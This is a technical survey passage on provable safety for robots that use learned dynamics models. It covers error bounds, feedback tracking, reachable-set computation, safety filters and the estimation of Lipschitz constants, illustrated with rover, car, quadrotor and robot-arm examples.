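Suppose a rover slips 10 cm to the left or right with equal probability, and its model predicts slips of 11 cm. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1 cm. Two other common measures are much less informative here. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the distributions have no outcomes in common, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. Both would give the same values if the model predicted slips of 10 m.

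Asadi and colleagues prove that if the model's prediction is within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the truth for every state and action, then after n steps of a fixed action sequence the distance is at most

Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^{n−1}).

K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the true transitions and the model. The model's random prediction can be treated as a random choice among deterministic functions, and the model's constant is the largest Lipschitz constant among those functions. The bound is exact for some deterministic linear models, so no general argument can improve on it.

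The bound can still be very loose. In a grid world that Asadi and colleagues use as an illustration, the model's constant K_F is 2, because an obstacle can block one of two neighbouring robots while the other moves away, doubling the distance between them. With K = 2, the bound after ten steps is 1,023Δ, even for a route that goes nowhere near an obstacle.

A Wasserstein bound also limits only the average error. If the Wasserstein distance is 0.16 m and every predicted position is at least 1 m from any crater, the bound shows only that the rover's probability of being in a crater at that step is at most 16%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require reducing the Wasserstein distance to 0.01 m or keeping every predicted position at least 16 m from any crater.

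### Correcting errors with feedback

The calculations so far assume open-loop execution, in which the rover carries out its planned commands without measuring its state. If it can measure its state, it can steer back towards the plan.

Suppose the model is f̂(s, a) = 1.1·s + a, with a one-step error of at most 0.01. In open loop, the gap between the rover and its plan can reach 11.6 after 50 steps. Now let the rover adjust each planned command by subtracting 0.2 times the current gap. The model's dynamics multiply the gap by 1.1 and the correction removes 0.2 of it, so the gap follows

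e_{t+1} ≤ 0.9 · e_t + 0.01

and never exceeds 0.1. The corrections never exceed 0.02, so the rover needs very little spare power to make them. The model is no more accurate than before, but the rover now removes part of the gap at every step instead of letting it grow. This works only if the one-step error bound also holds at the states and actions that the corrections produce.

Knuth and colleagues use feedback that would remove the gap between the robot and the plan in one step if the model were exact. Suppose the plan goes from s_k to s_{k+1}, but the robot is at a nearby state s̃_k. It chooses a new action ã for which f̂(s̃_k, ã) = s_{k+1}. The true next state is then within ε of s_{k+1}, regardless of earlier errors. The gap therefore stays within ε for the whole plan, and the bound doesn't involve a geometric sum.

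To make ã easy to find, they use a *control-affine* model, which predicts the next state as

f̂(s, a) = g₀(s) + g₁(s) · a,

where g₀(s) is a vector and g₁(s) a matrix. Finding ã then means solving a set of linear equations, with one equation for each state variable and one unknown for each control. A solution generally exists only if there are at least as many controls as states. An arm with seven joints under velocity control satisfies this, because its state is seven joint angles and it has seven velocity commands. A rover whose state includes position and speed, and whose only control is acceleration, does not. One command cannot correct both variables in one step.

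The planner must also ensure before departure that the corrected action will be within the robot's limits, without knowing exactly where the robot will be. The Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁ bound how much the equations can change within ε of the planned state, and therefore how large the correction can be.

### Planning inside the trusted domain

Knuth and colleagues' planner, LMTD-RRT, grows a tree of possible paths from the start by sampling actions and predicting their results. It adds a branch only if

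- the state and action are within r − ε of a training pair,
- a correcting action is certain to exist, and
- no state within ε of the predicted one is unsafe.

If the estimates of all three Lipschitz constants are high enough, the robot safely stays within ε of the plan and reaches the goal. Each estimate is high enough with probability ρ, so the guarantee holds with probability at least ρ³. In the experiments ρ was 0.975, which gives a lower bound of about 93%.

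They compared the planner with a naive one that used learned dynamics but ignored the trusted domain and did not check for a correcting action. To favour the naive planner, they also ran it with a model trained on more data and reported the smaller of its two errors. The table gives the largest deviation from each plan when the robot used feedback, averaged over many start and goal positions:

| Simulated system | Guaranteed bound | Mean, LMTD-RRT | Worst, LMTD-RRT | Mean, naive planner |
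|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 0.215 | 0.099 | 0.199 | 8.7 |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 10.6 |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.09 |

Knuth and colleagues give both values for the quadrotor's worst case, in different places, but either is far below the bound.

On the two-dimensional system, staying near the data was not enough without feedback. When Knuth and colleagues executed the safe plans in open loop, the mean deviation was 12.8, slightly worse than the naive planner's 10.4. The system drifted to the edge of the trusted domain, left it and diverged. On the quadrotor, adding feedback without the trusted domain increased the naive planner's mean deviation from 4.3 to 10.6, because a correction calculated from a bad model can push the robot the wrong way.

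The quadrotor's safe plans needed little feedback, since their mean deviation in open loop was only 0.02. In the quadrotor model, the next state is the current state plus a displacement that depends on the controls, so most errors add up instead of multiplying.

In a separate test with obstacles, the quadrotor followed plans from 500 random seeds without a collision. The arm moved from below a table to above it without a collision in all 20 runs. The arm's largest deviation was 0.107, close to the bound of 0.111, so the bounds are not always as loose as the quadrotor's results suggest. For the arm, the planner checked only random samples of the states within ε for collisions, so the guarantee is incomplete.

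The quadrotor model is also easier to control than the standard rigid-body model, with six controls for six states instead of four controls for twelve. Even so, Knuth and colleagues used nine million training pairs. Each pair has twelve coordinates, so a regular grid of that many points would have fewer than four along each axis. Halving the spacing would require about 4,000 times as much data. They kept the problem manageable by collecting data only near hover and assuming part of the dynamics was known.

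### Fewer controls than states

Many vehicles cannot return to their planned path in one step. A car that is slightly too far left has to turn right first, so its heading error grows before its position error shrinks. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, handle such systems with contraction theory. They look for a controller and a measure of distance, called a contraction metric, under which the gap always shrinks at some rate λ if there are no disturbances. In ordinary distance the gap may grow at first, but it is at most

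β · e^{−λt} · (initial gap),

where e is now the base of the natural logarithm and β allows for the temporary growth.

Model error acts as a disturbance that keeps pushing the system off its plan. The size of this disturbance depends on the gap, because a system that strays further from the plan may also stray further from the data. In the simplest case, where the metric is ordinary distance and the feedback correction is at most κ times the gap z, combining their inequalities gives

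dz/dt ≤ −λ·z + L_err·(1 + κ)·z + d₀,

where d₀ is the bound on the model error along the plan itself. If λ is greater than L_err·(1 + κ), the gap settles below

d₀ / (λ − L_err·(1 + κ)).

With λ = 1 and d₀ = 0.06, the tube would have a radius of 0.06 if the model error did not depend on the gap. If L_err·(1 + κ) is 0.4, the radius becomes 0.1. If L_err·(1 + κ) is 1 or more, model error can widen the gap as fast as the controller closes it, so there is no lasting bound from this argument. A strong controller can therefore be counterproductive, because large corrections lead to actions unlike those in the training data.

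Chou and colleagues train the model, the metric and the controller together to keep the tube small, then check that the controller contracts within the trusted domain. This check and the estimate of L_err are statistical, so the guarantee is again probabilistic. They tested the method on a car with 4 state variables, a quadrotor with 6 and a deformable object with 22. Their planner remained safe, while planners that ignored the tracking bound or the trusted domain sometimes lost control of the system.

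### Leaving the trusted domain

A robot with little data may have no route that stays inside the trusted domain. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) lets the robot leave that domain temporarily. The method replaces the Lipschitz bound with *conformal prediction*, which sets an error bound from the model's errors on data held back from training. If 95% of the held-back errors are below some value, that value is roughly a 95% bound for a new point drawn the same way.

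Points on a new route are not drawn in the same way as the held-back points, so Srinivasan and colleagues weight each held-back error by ρ^d, where d is the distance from its data point to the planned state and action. The designer now chooses ρ, which is at most 1. This weighting assumes that nearby points have similar errors, a softer form of the Lipschitz assumption. Their planner then chooses the path, the feedback and the tube together, so it can stay farther from obstacles where the model is less reliable.

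The formula for the bound limits how far from the data it can be used. It gives the new point a weight of 1 and treats its error as infinite, so a 95% bound is finite only if the weights of the held-back points add up to at least 19. When a planner leaves the data, a small ρ soon makes the bound infinite. A larger ρ keeps it finite for longer, but the bound then relies on errors at points that may be quite different from the new one.

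The guarantee includes a penalty for this difference, called the coverage gap, which nobody can measure exactly where there is no data. The failure probabilities allowed at each step also add up, so even with no coverage gap, allowing 1% at each of 20 steps guarantees the whole plan with a probability of only 80%. In simulations of a car with 4 state variables and a quadcopter with 12, the method was safer than planners that used a fixed error bound or no error bound, especially away from the training data.

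### Propagating sets through a neural network

A Lipschitz ball is often much larger than the set of states it has to contain, because it grows in every direction at the rate of the direction that stretches most. Suppose the spread in one state variable grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and the spread in another halves. After ten steps the ball is 2.6 times as wide in both variables, although the true spread in the second is about a thousandth of its original size.

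A box with a separate width for each variable avoids this problem, but it cannot represent relationships between variables. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45° at each step, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the previous box. After ten steps the calculated box is 32 times as wide as the original square, even though rotation does not change the square's size.

A better representation is c + A·z + I. Here c is the centre, z is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, A is the matrix that describes how the state variables depend on z, and I is a box that contains whatever the linear part misses. Rotating the set changes only c and A.

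Neural networks are harder to handle because they contain nonlinear functions. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes how the CROWN method encloses each operation between linear lower and upper bounds that hold for all the inputs the operation could receive, then combines these into bounds for the whole network.

For example, consider a tiny network that computes ReLU(y) − 0.5·y for y between −1 and 1, where ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and zero otherwise. The true output lies between 0 and 0.5. Three methods give different bounds:

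- The Lipschitz constants of the two terms are 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The output at y = 0 is 0, so the bound is [−1.5, 1.5].
- Intervals put the first term in [0, 1] and the second in [−0.5, 0.5], so their difference is in [−0.5, 1.5].
- Linear bounds put ReLU(y) between 0.5·y and 0.5·y + 0.5. Subtracting 0.5·y leaves [0, 0.5], which is exactly right.

The linear bounds do better because they preserve the fact that both terms depend on the same y.

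Shen and Chou (2026) use this idea in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* to calculate reachable sets fast enough for planning on a moving robot. For physical equations in continuous time, they use Taylor models, which approximate the motion over a short interval by a polynomial plus a box that contains the error. For neural networks, they use CROWN. Earlier tools converted the set to a plain box whenever they switched between the two methods, but Shen and Chou keep the linear part throughout. They also fix the size of the matrices so that a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel.

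On a neural dynamics model with three hidden layers, their program was about 100 times faster than a CROWN program that analysed all the time steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. An interval-based tool for continuous-time quadrotor dynamics was slightly faster than theirs, but its sets were much looser and were infinite in up to 95% of cases.

Shen and Chou also compared the reachable sets with 100,000 simulated trajectories:

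| System | State variables | Time to calculate sets | Time to simulate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrotor | 12 | 0.14 s | 0.26 s |
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 0.20 s | 2.25 s |
| Arm with ten joints | 40 | 0.05 s | 1.09 s |

After 100 steps of 0.02 s, the calculated sets for the six quadrotors were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the region the samples covered. For the arm, they were nearly twice as wide at the tip. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts and analysing each one reduced the arm's ratio to about one and a half, and the calculation then took 0.39 s. Samples can miss extreme cases, so the true ratios are somewhat smaller.

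Longer horizons remain difficult. Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor tests to five times the original horizon. For the neural controller in continuous time, 42% of the trajectories had infinite reachable sets. Among the rest, the median volume was 18.6 times that of the sampled region. Splitting the starting set reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2 times. For the discrete-time neural dynamics model, the ratio was only 1.9.

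The size of the bounds also depends on how the network was trained. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers that drove a simulated vehicle in almost the same way, with nearly identical true reachable sets. The CROWN bounds were much tighter for the controller trained with a larger penalty on the size of its calculated sets. Shen and Chou apply a similar penalty to dynamics models as well as controllers, which slightly reduces accuracy.

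Their planner uses the sets to reject risky action sequences. Under large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that used only the predicted path, especially on the quadrotor. They also ran it on a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, where it replanned about ten times a second. That demonstration was qualitative and did not certify the real arm as safe, because the guarantees apply to the learned dynamics.

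To cover the real system, the planner would have to enlarge the set at every step by the one-step model error ε, and the error bound would have to hold throughout the enlarged set. Shen and Chou suggest using conformal prediction to obtain such a bound. They also note that their method, designed mainly for smooth dynamics, still has trouble with contact. If the set of possible positions includes some where the pusher touches the block and others where it just misses, the next set has to contain the results of both.

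## From which states can a system with learned dynamics be kept safe indefinitely?

A tube around a plan covers only the steps in the plan. To stay safe after that, the system must end the plan in a safe invariant set, a set of safe states where some action always keeps the system inside the set. We can find the largest such set by working backwards from failure.

### Removing the states that cannot be saved

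An iterative algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the constraint and removes each one from which every action leads outside the set. Removing states can leave others with no action that stays in the set, so the algorithm repeats the test on the smaller set until a pass removes nothing. Every remaining state then has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the system can stay in the set indefinitely.

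For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its state is its distance p from the wall and its speed v, the constraint is p ≥ 0, and each pass covers one second. Under full braking from 20 m/s, the car travels 17.5 m in the first second, then 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 m before it stops. At 20 m/s, the first pass therefore removes distances below 17.5 m, the second those below 30 m, the third those below 37.5 m and the fourth those below 40 m. Later passes remove no more distances at this speed.

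A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, satisfies the constraint, but it needs v²/(2 · 5) = 40 m to stop, so it will hit the wall two seconds later at a speed of 10 m/s. The safe invariant set contains only the states with p ≥ v²/10.

Now suppose measurements show only that the car's brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s². The set must allow for the weakest brakes, so it shrinks to p ≥ v²/8, and a car at 20 m/s needs 50 m. If further measurements narrow the range to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², 42 m is enough. The range also has to be correct. If the brakes really deliver 3.5 m/s², a car that starts braking at 50 m will hit the wall at 7 m/s.

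### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

A system can also stay safe in an invariant set smaller than the largest one. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) certifies such a set for a particular policy π using a Lyapunov function, a smooth function W that is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate for W.

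Take all the states where W is at most some number c. If the policy lowers W at every step from every state in this set other than the goal,

W(f(s, π(s))) < W(s),

then the system can never leave the set, and it eventually converges to the goal. Control engineers call the set a region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as staying inside it. If there is also a constraint on the state, such as a wall, c must be small enough for the whole set to satisfy it.

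The inequality has to hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid on which every state is within τ of a grid point, and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Let L_W and L_π be the constants of W and the policy, and let L_f here limit the effect of changes in the state and the action together. Moving from a grid point to a state at most τ away has these effects:

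- The policy's action changes by at most L_π · τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1) · τ.
- The next state changes by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, so W at the next state changes by at most L_W · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ.
- W at the current state changes by at most L_W · τ.

The change in W over one step therefore differs between the two states by at most L_Δ · τ, where

L_Δ = L_W · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_W.

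If W falls by more than L_Δ · τ at the grid point, it must also fall at every state within τ of it.

The dynamics are uncertain, so the check uses an upper confidence bound on W at the next state. If the learned model predicts the next state μ(s) with an error of at most β · σ(s), this bound is

U(s) = W(μ(s)) + L_W · β · σ(s),

or the lowest such bound so far, if an earlier one was lower. The exact condition is that

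U(s) < W(s) − L_Δ · τ

at every grid point where W(s) ≤ c. If the error bounds hold everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set is a region of attraction with at least that probability.

For example, let L_W = 1, L_f = 1.1, L_π = 0.5 and τ = 0.01. Then L_Δ = 2.65, and W must fall by more than L_Δτ = 0.0265 at each grid point. Suppose W is 1 at some grid point, so its next value must be below 0.9735. The model predicts 0.9 and the uncertainty adds 0.1, so the upper bound is 1.0 and the point fails. If new data halve the uncertainty, the bound drops to 0.95 and the point passes.

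Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm uses data to enlarge the region. It takes the largest c for which every grid point in the set passes, so a single failure at W = 0.8 keeps c below 0.8, even if all the points further out pass. It then looks for the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, among those where U shows that the next state will stay in the region. The action is allowed to raise W for one step, because the policy can bring the system back. After the measurement, the algorithm updates the model and the policy and recalculates c. If the new policy has a smaller region, the system can go back to the old policy.

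The test cannot succeed very close to the goal. In the example, W cannot fall by 0.0265 where it is already below 0.0265, because W is never negative. The algorithm has to assume that W decreases there, relying on an initial policy that the designer already knows to be stable in a small region around the goal.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. Control had also improved considerably, and the pendulum never fell.

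The guarantee in this experiment was weaker than the theorem's. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative, so the confidence applied to each state separately rather than to the whole region. They also note that the grid would become too large in systems with many state variables.

### A game against the model's errors

The level sets of W may fit the true safe region poorly, and the certificate covers only one policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way to find the largest safe invariant set that any policy could achieve. Two closely related papers combine it with learned dynamics: *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) and *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017).

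Both start with an approximate physical model and collect everything it leaves out, such as air drag, into a disturbance d(s), which is an unknown Lipschitz function of the state. The analysis assumes only that d(s) lies in some set D(s), and treats the problem as a game in which an opponent may pick any disturbance from that set. The value function V(s) is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur starting from s, when the controller acts to maximize that margin and the opponent acts to minimize it. The controller can keep the system safe forever against every allowed disturbance if V(s) ≥ 0, but the opponent can force a violation if V(s) < 0.

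With time steps and a safety function g whose threshold is zero, the calculation starts from V₀ = g and repeats

V_{k+1}(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over d of V_k(next state) }.

This is the earlier removal procedure with a value assigned to each state, since V_k is negative at exactly the states removed after k passes. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, with brakes known to deliver 5 m/s², successive passes give 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10, after which the value stops changing. If the brakes are known only to deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², the final value function is V = p − v²/8. Fisac and colleagues work in continuous time, where the same calculation becomes a differential equation that they solve numerically on a grid.

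The learned model provides D(s). At each visited state, the robot measures its acceleration and subtracts the physical model's prediction. A Gaussian process fitted to these differences gives a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance at every state. Fisac and colleagues use its 95% interval as D(s). A higher confidence level gives a wider interval and a smaller safe set, which may be empty.

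Their proof also treats V as Lipschitz because f and g are. V is Lipschitz for any finite horizon, but over an infinite horizon it can jump, as in Li and colleagues' example. The sign of V is still correct on both sides of a jump, but a positive value does not show how far away the unsafe states are.

### Overriding the learner

Once V is available, a simple rule can protect any learning algorithm:

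- If V(s) > 0, apply the learner's action.
- Otherwise, apply the action that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance in D(s).

Such a rule is a *safety filter*. It lets the learner take any action in the interior of the safe set, because in continuous time the system cannot leave the set without first reaching its boundary.

A real filter runs at intervals, so it has to intervene slightly before V reaches zero. With V = p − v²/8, a car at 60 m and 20 m/s has V = 10, and the filter lets it accelerate. If the learner accelerates at 3 m/s², V falls by 35 m per second. If the filter checks only once a second, V will be −28 at the next check, when it is too late to stop. At 50 checks a second, V falls only about 0.7 m between checks, so at this speed and acceleration the filter can intervene at V = 0.7.

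Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on a real quadrotor learning to follow a changing target height. Its state was its altitude and vertical speed, and it had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A separate controller kept it level and in place horizontally. In the first test, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, and the disturbance bound was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere.

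The quadrotor immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought the quadrotor to a hover just above the floor. The filter kept intervening for a while, which slowed learning because the learner gained no useful information about its own commands while they were being overridden. After about 40 seconds the learner began to climb towards the target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following it. From then on, the filter intervened only during steep descents. Slides hosted by CPS-VO (2017), a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, attribute a flight like this one to Akametalu and colleagues' 2014 work.

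Akametalu and colleagues also suggest giving the learner the safety values, so that it learns to avoid the boundary and the system switches between the two controllers less often.

### When new data contradict the bound

The filter works only if D(s) contains the true disturbance along the whole boundary. If the interval at each state has 95% confidence, the confidence that every interval along the boundary is correct is much lower. If the errors at 25 boundary points were independent, the chance that all 25 intervals were correct would be only 28%. In practice, errors at nearby points are correlated, so the chance is higher but hard to calculate.

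The Gaussian process may also be overconfident. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that learns the height of a bumpy road from measurements with a gap in them. With unsuitable settings, the Gaussian process makes confident but wrong predictions inside the gap, where suitable settings would make it less certain.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that, for any α ≥ 0, the set where V ≥ α is invariant even if the bound holds only on that set's boundary. Suppose the last 20 m before the wall are wet, so the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² there, outside the bound of 4 to 6 m/s². A car at 20 m/s that starts braking 50 m from the wall, where V = 0, may hit it at 6 m/s. But every state with V = 20 is at least 20 m from the wall, on dry road. If the filter intervenes at V = 20 instead of V = 0, the car never enters the wet part.

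The system doesn't know in advance which α to choose, so Akametalu and colleagues adjust it using measurements of the disturbance. The reliability margin is the distance between a measured disturbance and the edge of the bound. If the bound is ±1 m/s² and the measurement is 0.9, the margin is 0.1. When the margin falls below a chosen threshold, the filter raises α to the current value of V and keeps the learner out of less safe states. The region stays smaller until the Gaussian process produces a new model. If a measurement is outside the bound, the guarantee no longer holds at that state. Akametalu and colleagues report that their method stayed safe in cart-pole simulations and quadrotor experiments where existing approaches failed.

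Fisac and colleagues use probabilities instead. Ideally, their filter would override the learner when the probability that the bound holds on at least one suitable boundary becomes too low. But the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at once, too few to represent many boundaries well, so they also offer a faster test that considers only the current state. Suppose the Gaussian process originally predicted a disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so the 95% bound was ±0.98. If new data move the mean to 0.8, the probability that the true disturbance is within the bound drops to 64%. The filter takes over if this probability is below the chosen threshold.

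The faster test guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the current state, so the system could still be heading somewhere dangerous. A Lipschitz argument shows how long the bound will remain valid. If the true disturbance is a distance m inside the bound, the bound holds for at least

m / ((L_d + L_D) · C)

seconds, where L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change between states, and C is the greatest speed at which the state can change. With m = 0.5, L_d + L_D = 0.5 and C = 2, this is half a second.

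In the second quadrotor test, the system replaced its initial disturbance bound with one learned from the first 10 seconds of flight. The update took about two seconds and produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the filter repeatedly stopped it from descending. A later update based on 20 seconds of data produced a safe set of intermediate size, and the quadrotor then followed its target with no further overrides triggered by low confidence.

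In the third test, Fisac and colleagues placed a fan on the floor to create a disturbance the model didn't include. They used a lighter quadrotor with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s² and switched the fan on after about 45 seconds. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground. When the filter also checked the measured disturbances, the quadrotor detected the airflow near the floor and stayed out of it for the rest of the flight.

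The check helped because the wind grew stronger gradually as the quadrotor descended, so the quadrotor received warning while it could still climb away. The calculated safe action was to climb, which also happened to lead out of the wind. A sudden gust at the edge of the safe set would leave no time to react. The local guarantee wouldn't cover a case where the safe action led further into the disturbed region.

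### More than a few state variables

The value at each state depends on the values at the states it can lead to, so the calculation needs a grid over all combinations of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. If computation time were proportional to the number of points and two variables took two seconds, four would take over five hours and six about six years.

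*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that the grid approach has been practical for at most six state variables. It lists a maximum of four for Akametalu and colleagues' paper and two for Fisac and colleagues'. A coarser grid saves time but gives a less accurate boundary. When a system splits into parts that barely affect each other, separate calculations for the parts can replace one large grid.

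Schoellig and colleagues' review compares Hamilton-Jacobi filters with two alternatives that avoid the large grid:

| Filter | How it describes the safe set | Work before use | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Value function on a grid | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Look up a stored value |
| Control barrier function | A function b that is nonnegative on the set | Find a valid b, which is often difficult | Solve a small optimisation problem for one step |
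| Predictive safety filter | States from which a safe backup plan exists | Find a small invariant set where plans can end | Solve an optimisation problem over many steps |

A *control barrier function* b limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. The filter makes the smallest change to the learner's action that keeps b from falling by more than, say, 20% per step. If b is 10 now, it must be at least 8 after one step and 6.4 after two, so it never becomes negative. For the car, b could be p − v²/8, and the filter would then start restricting the driver well before the last possible moment to brake. In harder problems, the set where b ≥ 0 is generally smaller than the largest safe set.

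A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action if a safe plan exists afterwards that ends in a known invariant set. For the car, that set could be all states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. Only this final set has to be known in advance, but the planning horizon limits which states the filter can certify. At 20 m/s, with brakes that may deliver only 4 m/s², the car may need five seconds to stop. A filter that plans three seconds ahead would therefore find no acceptable plan, even with the wall a kilometre away. With learned dynamics, the filter also has to keep a tube around the plan clear of unsafe states.

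Schoellig and colleagues recommend Hamilton-Jacobi reachability when there are few state variables, a barrier function when someone can construct a valid one, and a predictive filter when the system can do the extra computing as it runs. These methods can be combined. The program refineCBF, for example, starts with a candidate barrier function and uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to turn it into a valid one. DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network so that it can handle more state variables. The network only approximates V, so a positive output proves that a state is safe only if the output exceeds a known bound on the network's error.

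## Where does the Lipschitz constant come from, and what happens if it is too small?

Most of the guarantees discussed so far take a Lipschitz constant as given. An engineer can derive one from physical knowledge, compute one from the weights of a neural network, or estimate one from samples. A value that is too small can make a certificate false, and the three methods differ in how well they prevent this.

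### Physical knowledge

A physical formula can provide a Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere, including at untested states. Gravity gives a pendulum of length ℓ an angular acceleration of (9.81/ℓ)·sin θ, which changes by at most 9.81/ℓ per radian. For a length of 0.5 m, the constant is 19.6. If the length could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 m, the engineer uses the shortest length, which gives 21.8. The formula must include every effect that matters, such as a stop the pendulum can hit, where its acceleration changes much faster.

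Fiedler and colleagues suggest high-fidelity simulation as another source. Engineers can sample dangerous states in a simulator without breaking anything, but the constant they get is the simulator's. The real constant may be larger if, for example, the real ground has soft patches that the simulated ground lacks.

### The steepest slope in the data

Baumann and colleagues note that one can also approximate L from data. The obvious way is to calculate |g(s) − g(s′)| / d(s, s′) for every pair of measurements and take the largest value. A safety certificate needs an upper bound on L, but with noiseless data this value is only a lower bound, because L is the supremum over all pairs of states and the data contain only some of them.

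Suppose the rover drives in a straight line and measures safety margins of 10°, 9°, 8° and 7° at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. The margin changes by 1° per metre in these data, so the estimate is L = 1, and the margin of 7° certifies the next 7 m. Suppose the margin keeps falling at the same rate until 5 m, then drops from 5° to −5° over the next metre. At 6 m the rover is on a 30° slope, 5° over its limit, but still inside the certified stretch. The true constant is at least 10° per metre, so the rover should have certified no more than 0.7 m. Adding 10% to the estimate would have reduced the certified distance only from 7 m to 6.4 m. Measuring again at 4 m and 5 m would not have helped, because the margin was still falling by 1° per metre there.

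Noise causes the opposite error. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2° either way, two readings 1 cm apart on uniform ground can differ by 0.4°, which gives a slope of 40° per metre. At 1 mm apart the slope is 400° per metre, and two different readings at the same place lead to division by zero. The estimate then depends more on the spacing of the measurements than on the terrain. If the error is at most E, the engineer can use

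(|y − y′| − 2E) / d(s, s′)

for readings y and y′. This never exceeds L, so it removes the false steepness, but the result is again only a lower bound.

### Estimating the limit of the observed slopes

Knuth and colleagues, whose planner keeps a robot close to its training data, use extreme value theory to estimate how steep the slopes could get. For a function on a given domain, their procedure is as follows:

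1. Draw N_L random pairs of points, calculate the slope for each pair and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this N_S times to get N_S maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its location parameter γ is the largest value the distribution allows.
4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the fitted distribution with the observed one. Stop without an estimate if the test rejects the fit at the 0.05 level.
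5. Return γ̂ + c, where γ̂ is the fitted value of γ and c is a margin based on its standard error.

The reverse Weibull distribution has the cumulative form

F(w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and F(w) = 1 for w ≥ γ,

where α sets its scale and β its shape. The choice comes from the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem. If the maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a limiting distribution after rescaling, it must be a Fréchet, Gumbel or reverse Weibull distribution. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end, and here that end is L. To overestimate L with probability ρ, Knuth and colleagues set c to Φ⁻¹(ρ) standard errors, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At ρ = 0.975 this is 1.96 standard errors.

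For the error of the learned dynamics, they obtained these values:

| System | Samples for the estimate | γ̂ | c | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.56 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| Robot arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Robot arm, obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.37 |

All four fits passed the test, but a high p-value means only that the test found no clear mismatch. With few maxima, the test may miss a large mismatch. The usual form of the test also assumes that the distribution was chosen in advance, so fitting the distribution to the same maxima first makes the test easier to pass.

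The theorem's probability ρ also holds only in the limit as N_L goes to infinity, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a steep patch covers 0.1% of the domain. With 275 independent samples, there is a 76% chance that none falls in the patch. The maxima then come only from the less steep parts of the domain, and the fit may still look excellent. In the table, c adds at most about 6% to the estimate, which would be too little if the patch were twice as steep as everything else.

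The joint confidence in Knuth and colleagues' three constants is 0.975³, or about 0.927, if the estimates are independent, and at least 1 − 3 × 0.025 = 0.925 if they are not. Raising the joint confidence to 0.975 would require ρ of about 0.992 for each estimate, which would increase c from 1.96 to 2.39 standard errors. These probabilities refer to the draw of the samples, not to individual trips, so if a draw produces a constant that is too low, it affects every plan that uses that constant.

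### Bounds from a network's weights

The engineer has to measure only the model error on the real system, because the other two constants are properties of the learned model, whose weights are known.

A feed-forward network alternates multiplication by weight matrices with a simple activation function such as ReLU. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two inputs further apart. Since the constants of composed functions multiply,

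L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_n‖.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound. It is quick to compute and always valid, but it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

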